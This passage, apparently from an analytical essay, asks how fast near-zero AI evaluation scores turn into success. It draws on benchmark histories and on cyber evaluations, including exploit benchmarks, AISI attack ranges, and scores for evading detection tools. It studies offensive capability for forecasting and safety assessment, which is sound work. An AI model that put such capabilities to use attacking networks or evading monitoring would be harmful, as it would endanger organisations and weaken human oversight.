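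Seven months at AISI's pace is 1.5 doublings, which multiplies the odds of success by 2.8 if b is 1. That would raise a 1% success rate to just under 3%, or a 26% rate to 50%. Being seven months ahead of trend therefore matters much more for a model that is already close to success. A forecaster whose only evidence is ten failures doesn't know whether the tested model's success rate was nearer 1% or 26%.

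### A rare success and none at all

Ten attempts are too few to distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from a rate of zero, but the difference can matter a lot for the next model because reinforcement learning needs some successes to strengthen.

In a common version of this training, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that group. With groups of 64 attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has at least one success in 47% of groups, while a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has one in only 0.6% of groups.

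A developer's training run also includes many more attempts than an evaluation. A model with a success rate of one in a thousand would fail ten test attempts in a row 99% of the time, but it would succeed about 100 times in 100,000 training attempts. Training could then make the behaviour common. For this reason, the two browser attacks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed in several hundred attempts were a more serious warning than a success rate near 0% suggests. Mythos Preview often succeeded at attacks of this kind.

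*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts. Training had made good answers more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning, and it had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

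Reinforcement learning got past that limit in later experiments, so a true zero is less reassuring than it would be if the limit were general. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It solved some problems that the original model failed however many attempts it had. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) started with programming problems that a model never solved and first rewarded partial progress. After a long period near zero, the model's success rate rose abruptly to almost 100%.

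Partial rewards do not always work. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a model on a graph-search problem that it had never solved. Several methods designed for scarce rewards failed, including one that rewarded intermediate steps. Adding easier versions of the problem to the training data worked, because the model could learn from those first.

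These experiments used small models and problems with answers that a computer can check. In their results, the limit applies only when a developer trains solely on the hard task, rewards only complete success and starts from a true zero. Frontier developers are rarely in that situation. They train on large collections of tasks of varying difficulty, and a model that learns to write and debug complex software may acquire much of what an attack requires without practising attacks. Developers can also use a stronger model's solutions as demonstrations.

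How easily the next generation can improve on a near-zero score depends partly on the field. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. A hacking task with a hidden flag gives an immediate result, but a laboratory procedure may take weeks to fail, so training directly on it would be much slower.

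### Training compute as a guide to the next model

Forecasters have often predicted a new model's ability from its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. One reason to trust these forecasts less is that better algorithms have contributed more than additional compute to the growth in capabilities in recent years, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan also writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outside estimates of their compute were typically too high. The very strongest models may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), because Kaplan's claim covers only "most" of the models.

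A forecast of a model's ability based only on compute predicts no improvement if its successor uses the same amount. If algorithms are the main source of progress, that prediction will often be wrong, and a large advance can go untested under safety rules that require new tests only after a set increase in compute.

Pretraining loss, the error in predicting text before reinforcement learning begins, reflects some of the algorithmic gains that compute leaves out. But it misses everything that happens afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists models whose loss and ability moved separately:

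| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnet models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Sonnet models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

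The two developers measure loss differently, so loss figures are comparable only within a company. OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o at the same loss, which is about a year of progress at Epoch's rate. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss in the table but scored 12 points below o3.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. If the curve is right, pretraining is now adding to the gains from reinforcement learning, and a trend fitted to the earlier period would underestimate how fast models now improve.

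Progress at Anthropic also seems to have sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that the company's models have recently improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. If cyber horizons sped up by the same factor, the 31 months in the example would become about 16. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the finding.

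Whether the faster pace will last depends on its cause. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI systems helping with research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts that share below half, because the company would also have had good reason to buy more compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling research labour alone speeds progress up by 46%, and doubling both inputs doubles it. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage of chips could slow the next generation even if its final training run needs relatively few.

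The next generation may also exist before the public sees test results for the current one. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model at the time.

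## What followed near-zero scores in competitions and public benchmarks

Another way to judge a near-zero score is to look at what followed earlier ones. In one of the best-documented cases, no vehicle finished a robot race in 2004, and five finished it the following year.

### The DARPA Grand Challenge

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles entered. The Washington Times (2004) reported that eight did not reach the one-mile mark and that the race ended after about four hours. The failures included stuck brakes, broken axles, rollovers and faulty satellite navigation. Sandstorm, a modified Humvee from Carnegie Mellon University, went farthest. It covered 7.4 miles, about 5% of the route, before misjudging a hairpin bend by six inches, according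 to Carnegie Mellon's *No team finishes DARPA's Grand Challenge, but look how far they've come*.

DARPA doubled the prize and ran a second race, 132 miles long, in October 2005, 19 months after the first. DARPA (2006) told Congress that five vehicles completed the route, four of them within the time limit. It also said that 22 of the 23 finalists beat the best distance from 2004, although its table lists one of the 22 at 7 miles, about as far as Sandstorm went in 2004. The median finalist still covered only 26 miles, a fifth of the course.

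Dividing miles driven by the number of failures gives a rough measure of reliability. The 2005 finalists drove about 1,112 miles and 18 of them failed, or one failure every 62 miles. The 2004 vehicles can't have covered more than about 60 miles between them, so they failed at least once every four miles. Reliability therefore improved at least fifteenfold, although the two courses differed. A vehicle with the 2004 failure rate would have had almost no chance of covering 132 miles. If all 23 finalists had failed at a constant rate of once every 62 miles, as in Ord's half-life model, about three would have finished. Five did, probably because the best vehicles were much more reliable than the average.

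Applications rose from 106 to 195, and 160 of the 195 teams had not applied before. The winning team, from Stanford University, did not form until July 2004, so forecasters could not extrapolate from its distance in an earlier race. It tested a complete prototype that December and drove hundreds of miles autonomously before the race. The team used an ordinary Volkswagen and concentrated on the software that interpreted data from its lasers, camera and radar. DARPA concluded that every 2005 vehicle was mechanically capable of finishing and called the contest "in large measure a software race".

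The distances driven in 2004 gave observers some evidence about the next race. Carnegie Mellon's team had gone furthest, and its two vehicles came second and third in 2005. But the distances did not show how quickly engineers could fix the faults. People who had studied the runs had more evidence. A DARPA manager quoted in Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004) called the performances "extremely impressive" and noted that the course became considerably harder after five miles.

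Short tests later gave a better indication of which vehicles would do well. In May 2005, DARPA staff tested 118 teams' vehicles on a 200-metre obstacle course, and the results correlated well with performance in the race five months later. That race was held in the desert, and DARPA wrote afterwards that a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments "remains a challenge".

### The mathematical olympiads of 2025

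The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has six problems that require full proofs, each worth seven points. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts grade four attempts by each model at every problem in that year's contest. The best of the first six models tested averaged 2.0 points out of 42, or 4.8%. *Proof or Bluff?* concluded that language models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning".

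The score was already out of date as a description of the best models. The judges later graded Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 10.3 points. Petrov and colleagues list it among the models released before the problems became public. The 28 May update of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 12.6 points, compared with 2.0 for the original. Almost all of these points came from the two easiest problems, and even the best models scored close to zero on the other four.

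In July, OpenAI and Google announced that unreleased systems had scored 83% at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* notes that five of the six IMO problems were unusually easy that year, so the jump from 5% to 83% overstates the improvement. Publicly available models scored below 40% in *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on contests held after their release. Elicitation may explain part of that gap, since UCLA professor Lin Yang reported matching the 83% with the public Gemini 2.5 Pro and a better scaffold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* interprets the USAMO and IMO results of Google's Deep Think as realising existing potential.

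Comparing scores on the same problems avoids the difference in difficulty. In July 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy had scored 62% on the 2025 USAMO, but the company graded the answers itself and the problems had been public for months. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USAMO, which had new problems. Scores therefore rose from under 5% to nearly perfect in about a year.

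### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 of FrontierMath consists of research-level problems, some of which would take a specialist several days. Most leading models scored 0% on it in July 2025, according to *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025).

| Date | Best model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6% | 48 private problems |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | same problems |
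| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | same set after small corrections; larger token budget |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 41 private problems after major corrections |

Flaws in the testing caused some of the early failures. Grok 4 scored 2% when Epoch AI tested it in July 2025, but connection errors affected 8 of the 48 attempts and were generally counted as wrong answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records a tenfold increase in the token budget in November, because models kept running out, and a grading fault that had marked correct solutions wrong. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, so even perfect answers might have scored well below 100% on the original test.

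The corrections can't account for most of the rise. There is also little sign that OpenAI benefited from paying for the benchmark, which gave it access to 28 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

The odds of success rose about 600-fold in 14 months, or just over nine doublings. A time horizon that doubles every four months doubles only three and a half times in that period. Forecasts that assume the odds double each time the horizon doubles would therefore have greatly underestimated progress here, perhaps because Tier 4 problems are all broadly similar in difficulty and became solvable at about the same time. Traders on the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* also expected slower progress, at one point giving only a 4%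 chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games, but frontier models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one scaffold and 62.7% with another.

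The standard scaffold, which is the same for every developer's models, lets the model keep only its own notes between moves. The adapted scaffold also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations, which is how OpenAI designed the model to work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both scaffolds at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

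| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

An evaluator who ran the model only at low effort on the standard scaffold would have seen 17.5%, although a better way of carrying its reasoning forward was enough to reach 98%. The adapted runs were also cheaper, costing about $17,000 at maximum effort compared with $26,000 for the standard ones.

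The scaffold doesn't explain the whole rise since March, because even 62.7% is far above less than 1%. At maximum effort with the adapted scaffold, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected models that solved a game to need many more moves than people. ARC Prize describes frontier models' performance as almost binary, in that a model generally plays about as efficiently as a human once it understands how a game works. Counting moves would therefore have given little warning, because models had lacked the ability to work out the rules, and a model without that ability fails the game.

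### Zeros that lasted

Language models' scores stayed near zero for much longer on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the same test. François Chollet published its puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only about 5% in 2024, although developers had increased training compute enormously between the two. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% with far more computing power. The near-zero scores were limited to general language models, as a program written for the puzzles had solved about 20% of them in a 2020 competition.

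A forecaster who expected each new model to fail at ARC-AGI-1 would have been right for four years, until developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Nobody could have told from the earlier failures when that change would come.

The Google Lunar X Prize, announced in 2007, offered $20 million to the first privately funded team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back video. The organisers extended the deadline several times and closed the competition in 2018 with the prize unclaimed. Unlike the other zeros, which followed many failed attempts, this one gave little evidence about whether a landing would have worked, because no team had launched. One former entrant, the Israeli organisation SpaceIL, reached the Moon in 2019 but crashed.

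One near-zero score is too recent to classify. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested models on 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none. A model with an average success rate as high as 4.3% could plausibly fail all 68 problems, so the result can't show that the other four are worse than Astra. Models may also have found arguments that they couldn't express in Lean.

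### What the broken and lasting zeros had in common

The time and money needed to try again were a better guide to how much longer a score would stay at zero than the number of years it had already been there, which predicted little. Stanford's team could drive its car in the desert every week, and an AI developer can run thousands of attempts at a mathematics problem overnight. A failed Moon landing costs millions and may take years to repeat. A model's attempts at a simulated network cost little and produce immediate feedback, so cyber evaluations have more in common with the tests where scores rose quickly from zero.

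Progress also came faster when a test depended on a skill that developers were already improving for other reasons. Better reasoning raised scores in the olympiads, FrontierMath and the ARC tests without developers having to solve each one separately. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low while developers mainly made models larger, then rose with reasoning models. For a dangerous task, it therefore matters whether the missing skill is specific to the task or one that developers are working on anyway, such as finding and correcting errors in long pieces of work.

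Partial success was not a reliable sign that a breakthrough was near. Sandstorm drove 7.4 miles shortly before a breakthrough, but a specialised program scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1 more than four years before language models caught up. With so few cases, any of these patterns could be a coincidence.

### Why these histories overstate the speed of progress

Organisers usually choose tasks that nobody can do yet but that somebody might do soon. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends building benchmarks on which the best models initially score between 0.1% and 10%. Tasks chosen this way are likely to be solved sooner than a random sample of the tasks models cannot do.

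Even careful calibration to current models goes out of date quickly. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, included a set of questions chosen so that the models available in August 2026 would score between about 47% and 75%. Seven weeks later, 22 of the 108 models on its leaderboard scored above that range, and the best reached 91.6%.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities aim instead to represent a real harm. If the harmful task is far beyond current models, benchmark histories make it seem closer than it is. But evaluators also move to harder tests once models master the old ones, as cyber testers did when they went from quizzes to puzzles and then to whole networks. So the hardest test in use is often only a little beyond the best model, much like a new benchmark.

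Prizes and publicity also attract effort that an ordinary task would not get. The second desert race had almost twice as many applicants as the first. Developers compete openly for high scores in mathematics, but few would advertise a model's skill at making pathogens. Publicity may have less effect than it seems to, though. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) studied 60 language benchmarks and found no significant link between a benchmark's citations and how saturated it was, after accounting for its age. Keeping the questions private did not seem to prevent saturation either, although only four of the benchmarks did so.

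People are also more likely to remember the near-zero scores that later rose. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." The same applies to old benchmarks, because a test on which scores go from 0% to 98% makes news, while one that every model keeps failing may drop out of use.

### The search for a base rate

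A forecaster could use a base rate for how often near-zero scores have turned into success within a given time. The closest thing to one is in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, where Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results from 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision and sorted 1,079 histories of record scores by shape.

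| Shape of the history | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sharp rise | 241 | 22% |

The 22% is not the chance that a stalled score will jump. Ott and colleagues included a history only if it had at least five entries over at least a year. If every model scored zero on a benchmark, none would set a new record, so the benchmark could not be included. The histories came from 654 benchmarks, about a sixth of the total, and only about half of all the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. The shapes also show change relative to each benchmark's first and best scores, so a "stalled" score may have been 70% rather than zero. The data end in 2022, before most of today's models existed.

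Later studies have similar gaps. Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of their 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 43% of those less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old. But they chose widely used benchmarks, and their index measures how hard it is to tell the top five models apart, so a benchmark on which all five scored zero would also count as saturated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the best scores rose on every major benchmark it covered between 2020 and 2025, but these were benchmarks that developers continued to report.

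Benchmark builders' experience suggests that benchmarks now saturate faster. Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 44% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86% for GPT-4 in 2023. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the host of a discussion with two benchmark developers says that most new benchmarks last months and very good ones last a year or two. These figures cover the time until a benchmark stops being useful, whatever its starting score.

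The recent cases show that a near-zero score on a public, automatically graded test can become near-perfect in six to fourteen months. That is usually longer than one model generation, and the first improvement can be small. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the best score rose from 6% to 13% before the large gains, and on ARC-AGI-1, scores barely changed for several generations. None of this evidence gives a usable probability that the next model will succeed where the current one failed.

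A better base rate would need a list of tasks fixed in advance and a record of every failure. *FrontierMath Erdős* is a start, since its 68 conjectures were chosen for their interest and difficulty, with no upper limit on how hard they could be. If most are still unsolved in several years, they will count as lasting zeros.

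## What followed near-zero scores on cyber evaluations

Cyber evaluations resemble the public benchmarks on which scores rose quickly from zero, and several near-zero cyber scores have also risen quickly. The table compares results from models that AI developers, AISI and Irregular tested one after another. An exploit is a working attack that uses a weakness in software, and a checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training.

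| Test | Earlier model | Result | Later model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits for Firefox 147 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 in several hundred attempts | Claude Mythos Preview | 181 |
| Five-tier crash ladder | Claude Opus 4.6 | one crash at tier 3 | Claude Mythos Preview | ten at tier 5 |
| ExploitBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 41 | Claude Mythos Preview | 21 of 41 |
| ExploitGym | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 of 898 | Claude Mythos Preview | 157 of 898 |
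| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 with a later checkpoint |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | none | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Irregular's hard tasks | leading models until mid-2025 | near 0% | leading models of late 2025 | about 60% |
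| FrontierCyber, Elite tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | GPT-6 Astra | none |
| Evading detection | GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | GPT-6 Astra | 52% |

Mythos Preview appeared about two months after Opus 4.6, and GPT-6 Astra about two months after Sol, so most of the large changes happened within a single short generation.

### Writing exploits

In Carlini and colleagues' experiment, Opus 4.6 wrote two successful exploits for Firefox 147 and Mythos Preview wrote 181. Luck can't explain the difference, because two successes are consistent with a true average of at most about seven. If the two models had similar numbers of attempts, the success rate rose at least twentyfold.

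The crash ladder grades how severely a model can crash a program. At tier 5, the top tier, the model takes full control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once, while Mythos Preview reached tier 5 ten times.

Anthropic designed both of these tests and ran them on its own models. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change on two academic benchmarks that appeared soon afterwards. Anthropic ran the Claude models on both benchmarks.

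ExploitBench tests models on 41 since-fixed vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Chrome and many other programs. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has 300 turns to build a full exploit. Software then checks the result for 16 abilities, grouped into five tiers. For the higher tiers, it repeats the attack with memory arranged in different ways, so an exploit that works for only one arrangement fails.

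Each model had six trials at each weakness. In three of those trials, the scaffold added prompts to keep the model working if it stopped early and to warn it when it was running out of turns. Mythos Preview took full control of V8 on 21 of the 41 weaknesses. No other model did so with the same scaffold.

Opus 4.6 failed all 246 attempts, which puts a 95% upper limit of about 1.2% on its average success rate. Few zero scores in this field are based on so many attempts. But it had only six attempts at each weakness, so its success rate on any one of them could plausibly be as high as 39%.

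The zeros depended slightly on the scaffold, because one other model on the public leaderboard succeeded on 2 of the 41 weaknesses using a proprietary scaffold. Mythos Preview might also have learned some of the answers in training, since the weaknesses were public. But Cheng and colleagues describe an exploit for which that is unlikely. No public description of the technique existed, and Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's two creators, had privately discussed the same plan with another researcher and dismissed it as too complex.

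OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. In September, it reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. That score may not be comparable with 21 out of 41, because the leaderboard also scores models by how many of the 16 abilities they show. On either measure, the benchmark went from out of reach to nearly or completely solved in about seven months.

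ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched weaknesses in V8, the Linux operating system and many open-source projects. The model has two hours to break into a running program and retrieve a hidden flag. A second model judges whether the exploit used the intended weakness. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 tasks (1.7%) and Mythos Preview on 157 (17.5%).

The strict scoring rule made Opus 4.6 look weaker than it was, because it excluded exploits of other weaknesses, and an attacker would not care which weakness worked. With those exploits counted, Opus 4.6 captured 36 flags and Mythos Preview captured 226. The odds of success rose 12-fold under the strict rule and eightfold under the looser one, or by 3.6 and 3.0 doublings. If the odds double whenever the time horizon does, AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months implies 14 to 17 months of progress. In Epoch's trend analysis, which combined many benchmarks,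 Mythos Preview was only about seven months ahead of the trend.

Results on a third benchmark show how much a score can depend on a few tasks that every earlier model failed. In SCONE-bench, models find and exploit weaknesses in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The updated version contains 12 real cases and scores models by how much money they could have stolen in a simulation. Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed on all 12, and its total of $35 million was about 75% more than the next-best model's. Every other model failed all eight of its trials on one of the contracts. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the difference in revenue to Mythos Preview succeeding on every case.

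### Attacking simulated networks

UK AISI reports that experts arranged the weaknesses in its first ranges into a chain that starts after the attacker has gained access to the network. In "The Last Ones", the chain has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI found that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished 3 times in 10.

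The pass rates alone are weak evidence that Mythos Preview was the better model, though they do establish that it can complete the range. If both models had a true success rate of 20%, each would have an 11% chance of failing all ten attempts and a 32% chance of succeeding in three or more. The step counts and the exploit benchmarks are better evidence of how much the models differed.

In later tests, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed the full simulation by July.

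The newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. The first checkpoint had failed there after getting stuck in the office-computing part of the range, so a moderate improvement in a skill the model already had might have been enough. The near-zero score was therefore out of date before the developer had released a successor. AISI pointed out that later versions of the same model can bring large gains without a new release.

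AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. The range imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted route for a model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a test of whether a model can discover its own way through a network that experts have already reviewed for security.

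GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). He gave no date or probability, so nobody can score his statement as a forecast. Still, AISI had been tracking models' cyber abilities for three years and had more data than almost anyone else.

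Luck is a much less plausible explanation here than on "The Last Ones". The formula that gives an upper limit on the success rate after zero successes also gives a lower limit when every attempt succeeds. At 95% confidence, the lower limit is 76% for GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in all 11 attempts, and 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in all 12. If Sol also had 12 attempts, the upper limit on its success rate is 22%.

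AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The successful runs were long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half of its runs before they finished.

The newer models' approach suggests that Sol also lacked a skill. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in any of its earlier ranges. Sol had nearly completed "The Last Ones", but known methods and a planted route were enough there, so its record on that range was a poor guide to how soon a model would solve one without a planted route.

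Once a model succeeds every time, the pass rate hides further progress, just as it does near zero. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run, but the median time for a successful run fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

### Irregular's hard tasks

The longest of these records comes from Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, which covers about 18 months of private tests. The tests use a fixed set of puzzles, called Atomic Tasks, at three levels of difficulty. Experts wrote the puzzles, and Irregular keeps them secret so that models can't learn the answers in training. Scores rose steadily on the easy and medium tasks, but on the hard tasks they stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached about 60% by late autumn.

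Each score is an average over the best models available at the time, so the scores do not compare one model with its successor. Irregular also changed its scaffolds along the way, and it credits the rise to a combination of better reasoning, training data, scaffolds and tools. A forecaster therefore can't tell how much of the rise Irregular would have seen if it had retested the old models with the new scaffolds.

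Scores on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks rose similarly. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on these tasks 73% of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

In the same article, Irregular said that models still could not carry out a whole intrusion alone. They were good at individual actions but bad at keeping to a plan over thousands of steps, remembering the state of a network and recovering from dead ends. Irregular was wary of treating these weaknesses as stable, and about five months later Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", which requires all three abilities.

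### What hardly changed

Irregular's FrontierCyber is the clearest example of a score that stayed at zero. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but neither model solved any in the Elite category. Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

Irregular's predictions of difficulty have been only roughly accurate. Astra did better on Hard challenges (39%) than on Medium ones (30%). Sol succeeded on 14% of Easy challenges, 15% of Medium, 17% of Hard and 0% of Elite. A forecaster could not have predicted the zero from Sol's other scores, which hardly differed. The Elite challenges therefore probably differ from the rest in some way that the other categories do not measure, so improvement in those categories is weak evidence about when a model will first solve an Elite challenge.

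The set of challenges has also changed. In its earlier assessment of Sol, Irregular reported 19 successes out of 197 challenges, or 10%. On the later version, the same model solved 34 of 226, or 15%. Irregular compared Sol and Astra on the same version, so that comparison is fair. Comparing the totals in the two original assessments, which rose from 19 to 86, would overestimate the improvement.

Scores on evasion, the ability to avoid detection by security and monitoring tools, barely changed, from 51% for Sol to 52% for Astra. They were never near zero, but they show that a large advance in one part of an attack need not bring an advance in another. On Irregular's other groups of Atomic tasks, Astra scored 100%, up from Sol's 94% and 85%. Sol's scores on those groups left little room for improvement, whereas nearly half of evasion attempts still failed.

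A newer model can even do worse on some tasks. Sol had solved all 22 medium and hard Atomic challenges at least once, while Astra solved 20 of 22. If the two models had different numbers of attempts or slightly different tasks, that could explain the drop. On CyScenarioBench, a test of longer attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%, and Astra solved one scenario that none of OpenAI's earlier models had solved.

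### How test conditions affect the comparison

AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. This helped the comparison between models, because Sol was less likely to fail by refusing, but it means the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access.

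Zero Energy also had automatic protection but no security staff or AI system responding to the attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other differences from a real company's network. AISI had turned off one built-in Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent updates. The models only had to recover one administrator's credentials. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Its small size could make the task easier or harder, since an attacker has less to search but also fewer ways in.

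A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. This weakens the claim that the Astra models can break in from outside. The error doesn't explain why they succeeded where Sol failed, because all three models faced the same range. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

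Some of the exploit tests also left out defences. ExploitGym's standard setting turns off several protections. FrontierCyber disabled the browser sandbox, a barrier that stops a web page's code from reaching the rest of the computer, so GPT-6 Astra's exploit for a common browser would need a second exploit to work against most users. ExploitBench kept V8's own sandbox on, and getting past it was the main obstacle for every model except Mythos Preview.

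The earlier and later models usually faced the same conditions, so these caveats apply more to estimates of real-world danger than to the size of the improvement. But the conditions determine which generation appears to make the breakthrough. With active defenders and no foothold, GPT-6 Astra might also have scored near zero on Zero Energy, and the breakthrough would have appeared in a later model. Active defenders would also make evasion more important, and that is the skill that did not improve between Sol and Astra.

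### Whether the table is a fair sample

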